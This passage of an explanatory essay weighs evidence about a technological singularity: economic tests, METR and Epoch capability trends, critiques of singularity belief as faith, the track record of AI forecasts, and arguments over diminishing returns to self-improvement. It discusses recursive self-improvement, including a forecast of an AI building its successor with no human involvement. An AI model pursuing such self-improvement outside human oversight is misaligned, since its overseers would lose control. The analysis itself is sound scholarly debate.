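Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve, the stage at which growth starts to look explosive. He argued that growth has no serious effect on society until it reaches about 10 per cent of its ceiling, so a trend at its knee has only about a tenfold rise left. But he also pointed out, correctly, that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. His estimate is therefore no more reliable than Kurzweil's use of the knee.

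Modis's own ceilings turned out to be too low. In 2012 he put the ceiling for Internet use at 72 per cent of Americans, but about nine in ten are now online. He expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold. Intel's newest server chip that year had 3.1 billion, and by 2023 Apple was selling a processor with 92 billion, about 30 times as many. He expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but growth over the next ten years was somewhat faster than over the previous ten.

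Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend on his curve having a knee. He also denies that growth will become infinite, so nothing in the curve's shape singles out 2045. He chose that year because he expected the machine intelligence created in it to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus asked what signs of an approaching singularity would appear in economic statistics, rather than extrapolating. He defined a singularity as economic growth that keeps accelerating without limit as computers improve. He released a first version of his paper in 2015 and the final one in 2021.

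Cheap computing does not guarantee runaway growth, because people also need food and other physical goods, which take labour, energy and materials to make. Growth can run away only if the elasticity of substitution in production, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, is above 1. Suppose information and everything else start out equally important, and information then becomes 100 times more plentiful while everything else stays fixed. In the standard formula, output rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2. If it is 0.5, output less than doubles, however plentiful information becomes.

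Nordhaus could not observe the elasticity of a future economy, so he looked for trends that should appear if information were coming to dominate the economy. He compared prices and consumer spending in 89 categories of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Categories that became relatively cheap tended to take a smaller share of spending, whereas runaway growth would require their share to rise.

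| Condition | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No, it was slowing |
| Prices of investment goods fall ever faster relative to wages | No |
| The stock of capital rises rapidly relative to output | No |
| Capital takes a rising share of national income | Yes, modestly |
| Information takes a rising share of the capital stock | Yes, but only to 6 or 7 per cent |

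Summaries of the paper agree that only two of its tests pointed towards a singularity, though Futurism counted seven tests and Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, counted six, with four rejected. Even the two favourable trends were so slow that Nordhaus put a singularity no earlier than 2100, according to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*.

The tests are good evidence that computers had not started runaway economic growth by the 2010s, but they are weaker as a forecast. Nordhaus's data come from before language models, and the elasticity could change once machines can do work that only people could do before. National statistics also would not show the start of the kind of explosion Yudkowsky described, inside one project that had not yet sold much.

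### METR's time horizons

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, measures something closer to the abilities in Good's argument. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time.

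METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent after correcting its method. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

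The doubling time depends on where the measurement starts. In METR's January table it was 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. Anthropic gave that figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Small differences in the rate soon become very large differences in the forecast:

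| Doubling time | Horizon a year after 16 hours | Horizon two years after |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 58 hours | 210 hours |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 89 days | 275 hours | 4,700 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the last column runs from about five weeks of work to more than two years.

The data fit exponential growth that became faster around 2024. The doubling time fell from 196 days to 131 and then 89, but this is weak evidence of hyperbolic growth because the three periods overlap and the later estimates do not continue the fall. METR's tests cannot currently show whether growth has begun to speed up further or level off, because they contain too few long tasks. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models have already reached that limit.

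The series also cannot reveal a nearby ceiling. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would go from 10 per cent of its ceiling to half in about thirteen months, and METR's margins of error are much wider than the 10 per cent by which it would fall short of exponential growth at the start. A horizon that rose towards infinity would not prove an explosion either, because a machine with finite ability would have an infinite horizon if it completed half the tasks at every length.

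### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index do not reach a maximum in the same way, because the index combines many tests of different difficulty and Epoch can add harder ones. Whether such a score measures intelligence is a separate question. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Its *GPT-6 Astra* gives 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

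Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore sped up once and has risen steadily since. Epoch's estimates use many more models than the four above, which on their own would show the rate still climbing, from about 9 points a year to 12 and then 16.

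Progress may be fast even if the index rises steadily. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) repeat the computer scientist Toby Walsh's warning that growth can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. The index has no natural unit, so 14 points a year could correspond to exponential growth in a more useful measure, such as the length of task that AI systems can complete in METR's tests. But if progress were hyperbolic on the index itself, the yearly gain should keep rising, and it has not clearly done so since 2024.

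The increase in 2024 also has an ordinary explanation. Developers introduced reasoning models such as o1 at about that time, so the increase may be an example of the pattern Kurzweil describes, in which a new method takes over as an older one slows. The index cannot show how much more improvement that method can produce, and it cannot separate AI systems' contribution to their own development from the effect of more researchers, money and chips.

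## Singularity belief as faith, and the record of the forecasts

When measurements fit several growth curves equally well, people can choose the one they would like to be true. Several critics think believers in the singularity have done this. They see the belief as an old religious hope of escaping death and entering a perfect world, with computers in place of God.

### The religion charge

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has made the most detailed case. He writes about what he calls "Apocalyptic AI", mainly the books of Kurzweil and of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected people to move their minds into machines. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list the four beliefs that he finds there:

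- mind and body are separate, and so are software and hardware, and machines and living things;
- people suffer from being biological, because brains learn slowly and bodies die;
- a glorious world of computation will replace this one and spread across the universe;
- people will enter it by uploading their minds, which means copying them into computers.

Geraci compares these beliefs with Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, and finds even the order of events similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first creates a paradise on earth, and then machines replace biological life. Geraci adds in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that other ways of thinking about robots and AI are common in Japan. If the belief came only from facts about computers, it should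 depend less on where people grew up.

This description fits Kurzweil well but fits Good badly. Good's argument is about who designs machines, and it offers nobody eternal life.

John Horgan, a science journalist, called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one in "The Consciousness Conundrum", an essay for a 2008 special issue of IEEE Spectrum. The issue's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, is named after the moment when some Christians believe the faithful will rise to heaven. Horgan's main argument was that neuroscientists didn't know how the brain's electrical signals represent thoughts, so they were nowhere near copying a mind. That is still a good reason to doubt that people will upload themselves in the 2030s, but machines don't need to copy the brain to become intelligent, so it is a poor reason to doubt that they will.

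Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, also concentrates on uploading. Suppose a computer scans a woman's brain and runs two copies of her mind. If each copy is the original woman, the two copies must be the same person, yet they can lead separate lives. Proudfoot considers several solutions to this problem and finds difficulties in all of them. She suggests that people believe in uploading because it eases their fear of death, as belief in heaven does. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, agrees that the belief resembles religion but considers her puzzle nitpicking. He thinks a person stays the same through continuity, so replacing a body one part at a time might preserve someone, while a copy made after death would not. Kurzweil's plan to connect living brains to computers gradually is closer to this kind of replacement.

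Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, and two co-authors objected mainly to the lack of evidence for the singularity. They compared it to a miracle, since both are momentous, unseen and distant in time, and asked what could justify believing in it. They examined Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will exist eventually unless something prevents it. They said this is uncertain because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can, and an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. Nor has anyone observed a superintelligence. They concluded that believers are fideists, people who believe on faith alone, though the singularity might still happen.

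The critics set a very demanding standard, since most reasonable beliefs about the future are probable rather than certain. Michael Anissimov, a writer who supports the singularity idea, objected that the critics gave no good reason to think that human minds have such extraordinary powers. Vinge replied that nobody can prove claims about future engineering, so planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. The critics had suggested one milestone, a machine that writes a program when given a simple function in mathematical notation. Vinge thought the software of 2012 could probably do that, and language models now do it routinely.

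The charge of believing without evidence has therefore become much weaker against the expectation of human-level AI. It is still fair against anyone who is certain that an intelligence explosion will follow, because the case for that depends far more on argument than on observation.

### What motives can and cannot show

People's reasons for wanting something to be true do not make it false. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed that the universe began in a tiny, dense state, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like religion. Astronomers settled the question in the 1960s by detecting the radiation left over from the early universe. Proudfoot acknowledges that her explanation of why people believe in the singularity does not refute it, any more than it refutes religion.

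Sceptics have motives too, since many people would like to think that human intelligence is special and that no machine will ever equal it. Hope doesn't explain every believer either. Yudkowsky expects the explosion and fears it. He told Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that even if he could make the world's laws, people would still be working to "an unknown deadline". Geraci can answer that an apocalypse has always frightened people as well as consoled them. But if both hope and fear count as signs of religion, almost any strong feeling about the future will count.

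Motives matter most when the evidence leaves room for judgement. A hopeful forecaster may prefer early dates, count half-right predictions as right, or replace a date that has passed with a later one and remain just as confident. The record of past forecasts shows whether forecasters have done these things.

### Dates within a lifetime

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive late in their own lives, just in time to save them. He called this the Maes–Garreau law. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected public predictions of mind uploading and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The dates reportedly matched in every case. Kelly heard this from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

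Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the idea on predictions of human-level AI. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. If the law held, most of the predicted dates should have been close to the predictor's expected death. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, were within five years of it. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 17 per cent would have been that close.

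AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another check on a later version of the data. If the law held, older people would expect AI sooner, because they have less time left. The correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted number of years until AI was −0.017, practically zero.

Both results count against the law for predictions of human-level AI. They don't test it for predictions of uploading, which would save people from death much more directly, so Maes might still have been right about the people she studied. Many people do predict AI within their lifetimes, but anyone under fifty who says "in twenty years" makes such a prediction, whether or not they are thinking about death.

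Armstrong and Sotala found better support for a different suspicion, that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away. Of the 95 dated predictions, 34 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A date at that distance would suit a forecaster who wanted the subject to seem urgent but did not want the prediction tested soon.

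Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's. This widely repeated finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. One of its categories was "expert authority", and some people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared both inside and outside it. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

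| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the differences between them are large. People who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do. They may be hopeful because it is their life's work, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought success was near. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

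### Good's and Vinge's dates

Good gave at least four dates, which *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced in the original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", and in 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Result by October 2026 |
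|---|---|---|---|
| Good: a really useful artificial brain | 1959 | About 1972 to 1989 | Failed |
| Good: an explosion in science | 1962 | 1978 | Failed |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | By 2000, more probably than not | Failed |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | About 1984 to 2004 | Failed |
| Clarke: an ultra-intelligent machine | About 1970 | Probably by 2001 | Failed |
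| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 1993 | By 2023 | Disputable |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | 1999 | By 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

All four of Good's dates were too early, so his judgement of timing deserves little trust. He did move his date later as time passed, which is reasonable after a failure. He had also said that the dates were only guesses, and an event that is "more probable than not" may still not happen. His argument for an explosion did not depend on the date.

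Vinge's 1993 paper contains two forecasts that people often confuse. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* quotes the more dramatic one, that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. No superhuman intelligence existed when those thirty years ended in 2023, though someone could argue that the means did, if today's methods turn out to be enough. The more careful forecast runs to 2030.

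### How optimistic early researchers were

The early failures have given AI a reputation for promising human-level machines in every decade. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and many of the original predictions, and concluded that this reputation is partly unfair. He found that optimism was greatest between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts predicted human-level AI within a few decades. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders.

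Some famous early predictions also look different in context. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to do any human job within twenty years, but he said in the same passage that people would keep their economic advantage in many jobs, including driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, as expecting a machine of average human intelligence by 1978 at the latest. Minsky said the reporter had invented the quotation. The reporter also wrote that a robot called Shakey could travel around the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor, and he called Alan Turing "Ronald".

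A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is a better guide to what the field believed. Of those who estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence, 27 per cent said within twenty years, 32 per cent said between twenty and fifty, and 42 per cent said more than fifty. The first two groups were wrong, because machines had not reached that level by 2022. Most respondents were therefore too optimistic, but a large minority were not. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years, which could still prove correct.

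Experts made these mistakes too. In 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten researchers could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged this a careful plan by the best-qualified people alive, but it was far too optimistic. Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, was more accurate in predicting that progress would stall after the early successes.

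### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil made enough predictions for others to score his accuracy. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described life in 2009, and Armstrong and colleagues divided the description into 172 statements. Nine volunteers each received the statements in random order and judged as many as they could, and one judged all 172. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years.

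| Verdict | Number of judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers found about 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues called this impressive because many of the statements were very specific. One was that people would be combining unused computers on the Internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. A separate group of volunteers, who worked without randomisation, was harsher, judging 57 per cent false or weakly false.

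The 42 per cent figure is hard to judge because the volunteers did not assess another computer engineer's predictions for 2009 for comparison. Some of Kurzweil's statements also described things that already existed in 1999 but were less common then. One volunteer made almost a third of the judgements, though averaging by volunteer changed the results by only about one percentage point.

Kurzweil rated his own forecasts far higher. One review he commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct (94 per cent), and another counted 127 of 147 (86 per cent). He added that even the wrong ones "were not all wrong". Some of the gap may come from dividing the text into statements differently, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. He seems to have given himself the benefit of the doubt very often, as one would expect if singularity belief were a faith, but most people also do this when they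 judge their own work.

Armstrong and colleagues advised readers to trust Kurzweil's trend lines more than his judgement about how closely he had followed them. His longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. In 2020 Armstrong organised a similar test of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged roughly half of them false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. Some were wrong mainly about timing. Kurzweil expected people to be using automated personalities as companions and teachers by 2019, which became common a few years later. If his predictions for 2029 and 2045 are off by similar amounts, he could be right about the direction of change but wrong about the timing by a decade or more.

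His 2029 forecast, at least, will be judged fairly. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet a combined $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by then. Three judges will each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each, and the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. This is much harder than fooling someone in a five-minute chat, which language models can already do.

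### Sceptics by the same standard

People who doubted rapid progress have also made wrong forecasts. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

More recent forecasts have proved wrong sooner. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13 per cent, but it was 50 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the probability at 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters,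 people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put it at 2.3 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A grades on five of six of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just received a D on one of them, and two months later GPT-4 earned an A on another.

Sceptics have had successes too. David Levy won his chess bet against McCarthy, and the 42 per cent in the 1972 survey who expected a wait of more than fifty years were right. A simple count of failures would be unfair to believers, because sceptics give dates less often, and a claim that human-level AI is "a long way off" is hard to prove wrong.

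Forecasts of human-level AI made before about 2000 were far too optimistic, while forecasts of scores on particular tests made after about 2020 were often too pessimistic. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that recent test results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress. This is only a moderate reason to expect the same experts' dates for human-level AI to be somewhat late, because a model can do better than expected on every test and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

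### Current forecasts

Forecasts made in 2026 range from the next two years to the middle of the century or later. Much of the range comes from different definitions.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | One system passes a short Turing test, a test of ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does very well on exam and programming questions | October 2032 |
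| Superforecasters | AI does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The first two rows come from a July 2026 list of questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. About 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other. The other two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), which reports a survey from April and May.

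The 2028 and 2050 forecasts are therefore about different events. An AI could meet the first definition while being useless as a lawyer or an accountant. Metaculus forecasters are also volunteers, and they may be keener on AI than the experts the institute recruited.

The condition in the last two rows also matters, because the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and the chance would pass 50 per cent only after 2050.

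The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about machines taking over every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same world, so the researchers can't have had a settled view of when it would arrive.

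None of these forecasts is about an intelligence explosion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one that comes closer. In May 2026 he put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*. Clark knows more than most people about what the latest models can do, but his company benefits if investors believe him. Even if he is right about the date, the successor might be only slightly better than the AI that built it, and the next improvement might be harder to find.

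## Diminishing returns to self-improvement

An AI that builds its own successor will not set off an intelligence explosion if each successor is harder to improve than the last and the gains dwindle. Good did not consider this possibility in his famous paragraph. The philosopher David Chalmers thought it was perhaps the most serious difficulty with self-improvement itself. Economists have since written the objection as an equation that researchers can use to estimate whether the gains would dwindle or grow.

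### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument in numbered steps, so that critics would have to say which step they reject. He distinguished three levels of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

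1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each step of Chalmers's argument applies only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, shortages of resources, and decisions by people or machines to stop. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claims about dates are much weaker than Good's or Kurzweil's.

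The third premise describes the explosion. Suppose a machine is more intelligent than its maker by some margin. If it can build a machine that exceeds it by at least the same margin, and that machine can do the same, a long enough chain of machines will reach AI++. The chain continues only if every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers named this the proportionality thesis and called it the "most crucial assumption" in the argument.

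The thesis does not have to hold forever. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence a hundredfold. But Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail, with a gain of 10 per cent leading to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if that series never ended, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent.

Chalmers answered that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. He thought Alan Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. He therefore expected a 10 per cent gain in ability to make the next gain much larger than 10 per cent. Even if returns did diminish, he argued, a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would produce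 some of the effects of an explosion.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's article. In one, Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he had excluded this by defining a minimum size for each step. His answer is logically correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers agreed that the argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

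He also repeated a parody that a teacher suggested to him at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because a pupil's brain limits what even the best teaching can achieve. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, the form alone cannot make Good's argument convincing. Defenders of Good's argument also need evidence that gains carry over better from one machine to the next than from teacher to pupil.

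### Gains that shrink

"The Singularity Isn't Near", by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves (MIT Technology Review, 2011), argues against Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity and gives a reason to expect shrinking gains. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that the software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that science would have to speed up massively to understand the brain in such detail by 2045.

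In "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in MIT Technology Review in 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that progress in understanding human intelligence would slow because of a "complexity brake". As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes longer. Ray Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. He argued that because the genome contains the brain's basic design, that design must be far simpler than the finished brain appears.

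Developers have since made most of their progress by building AI systems from scratch. They trained language models without any detailed understanding of the brain, so slow progress in brain science did little to hold them back. The complexity brake may still apply to AI research, as AI systems become harder to understand and improve. A machine that can read an entire scientific literature would be less limited than people by the need to specialise, but it would still have more to discover before each advance.

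Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, put the objection in its simplest mathematical form. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within thirty or forty years and argued only against the runaway growth that others thought would follow. Most AI systems, he wrote, improve quickly at first and then become very hard to improve further. An AI could therefore improve itself infinitely often and still stay below a fixed limit. Suppose it starts at 1, its first gain is a half, and each later gain is half the one before:

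1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

After three improvements the machine is at 1.875, and after ten it is at 1.999, but it never gets beyond double its original intelligence.

The same thing can happen when difficulty rises less abruptly. Suppose the work needed to design a mind increases with the square of its intelligence, and a human team at level 1 builds a machine at level 2. That machine does twice as much work as the team in the same time, but doubling the work makes the resulting design only about 1.4 times as intelligent, so its successor is at about 2.8. The next machines are at about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches 4, so there is no explosion even though each machine is more intelligent than its maker.

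Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains do not have to add up to a finite total. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the harmonic series as his example:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + …

This sum grows without limit, so diminishing returns do not always produce a ceiling. Walsh's example has one because he chose to halve each gain.

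But the harmonic series grows so slowly that it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. If each generation took a month, the machine would need more than a thousand years to become ten times as intelligent. Even if each machine worked faster in proportion to its intelligence, the process would take more than a century. An explosion therefore requires growth that is fast as well as unlimited.

Yampolskiy also suggested that a better machine might find better improvements, so returns might not diminish at all. That is possible, but it amounts to assuming something like the proportionality thesis. Neither he nor Walsh offered measurements that would show which series AI research resembles.

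### Thorstad's case

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most detailed case against the proportionality thesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only how fast they would improve after that.

He considers Chalmers's example of Turing a very weak basis for a general rule. It comes only from the birth of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Turing's machines also had no obvious ability to design other machines. These objections seem right, and they leave Chalmers with little support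 for the thesis beyond its plausibility.

Thorstad also thinks that claims of enormous growth start out implausible and need very strong evidence. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough to make it likely. The demand for strong evidence is fair, though very large increases are not unusual in computing. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase.

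He uses those figures to argue that intelligence must grow much more slowly than the hardware it runs on, since hardly anyone would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly.

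The chess result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a gain of 400 points on the usual rating scale multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. But Thorstad's point, which resembles Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", does weaken arguments that rely on exponential growth. It weakens arguments that rely on hyperbolic growth less. If intelligence rose only with the logarithm of some underlying quantity, and that quantity grew hyperbolically, intelligence would still rise faster and faster.

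He also argues that bottlenecks could limit self-improvement, whether a single step that cannot be sped up or shortages of energy, materials and computing power. Similarly, if nine-tenths of the steps in a program become instantaneous and the rest cannot be made any faster, the whole program runs only ten times as fast.

Thorstad's best evidence for diminishing returns comes from the history of research. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

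Computer chips are the most relevant case. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found in 2020 that doubling transistor counts about every two years took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that research productivity falls in this way because the problems get harder, so it would fall for artificial researchers too.

Thorstad is probably right that research productivity falls, but this does not by itself prevent an explosion. The chip industry kept up its pace by adding researchers, and an AI that improves itself does the equivalent, because better software lets the same computers do more research. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders already include falling productivity in their models. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on whether the supply of research rises faster than the difficulty of the problems.

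### The threshold

Economists describe the contest between them with an equation for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do. L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. Economists usually take it to be at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Constant research effort produces exponential growth if β is 0 and slowing growth if β is above 0.

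As long as people do the research, L grows only when companies hire more of them. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed set of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β),

where k is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k·A^(λ−β).

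The ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1, the growth rate of A rises as A rises, so self-improvement speeds up and growth is hyperbolic. If r equals 1, the rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls and self-improvement slows down.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and, for simplicity, that β is 1, which makes the factor 2^(1−r). An r above 1 then requires a λ above 1, which is more than economists usually allow. If λ and β were both smaller but in the same ratio, the doubling times would change in the same direction, but more slowly.

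| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 78 months | 363 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 1.9 | 6.4 months | about a day | 26 months |

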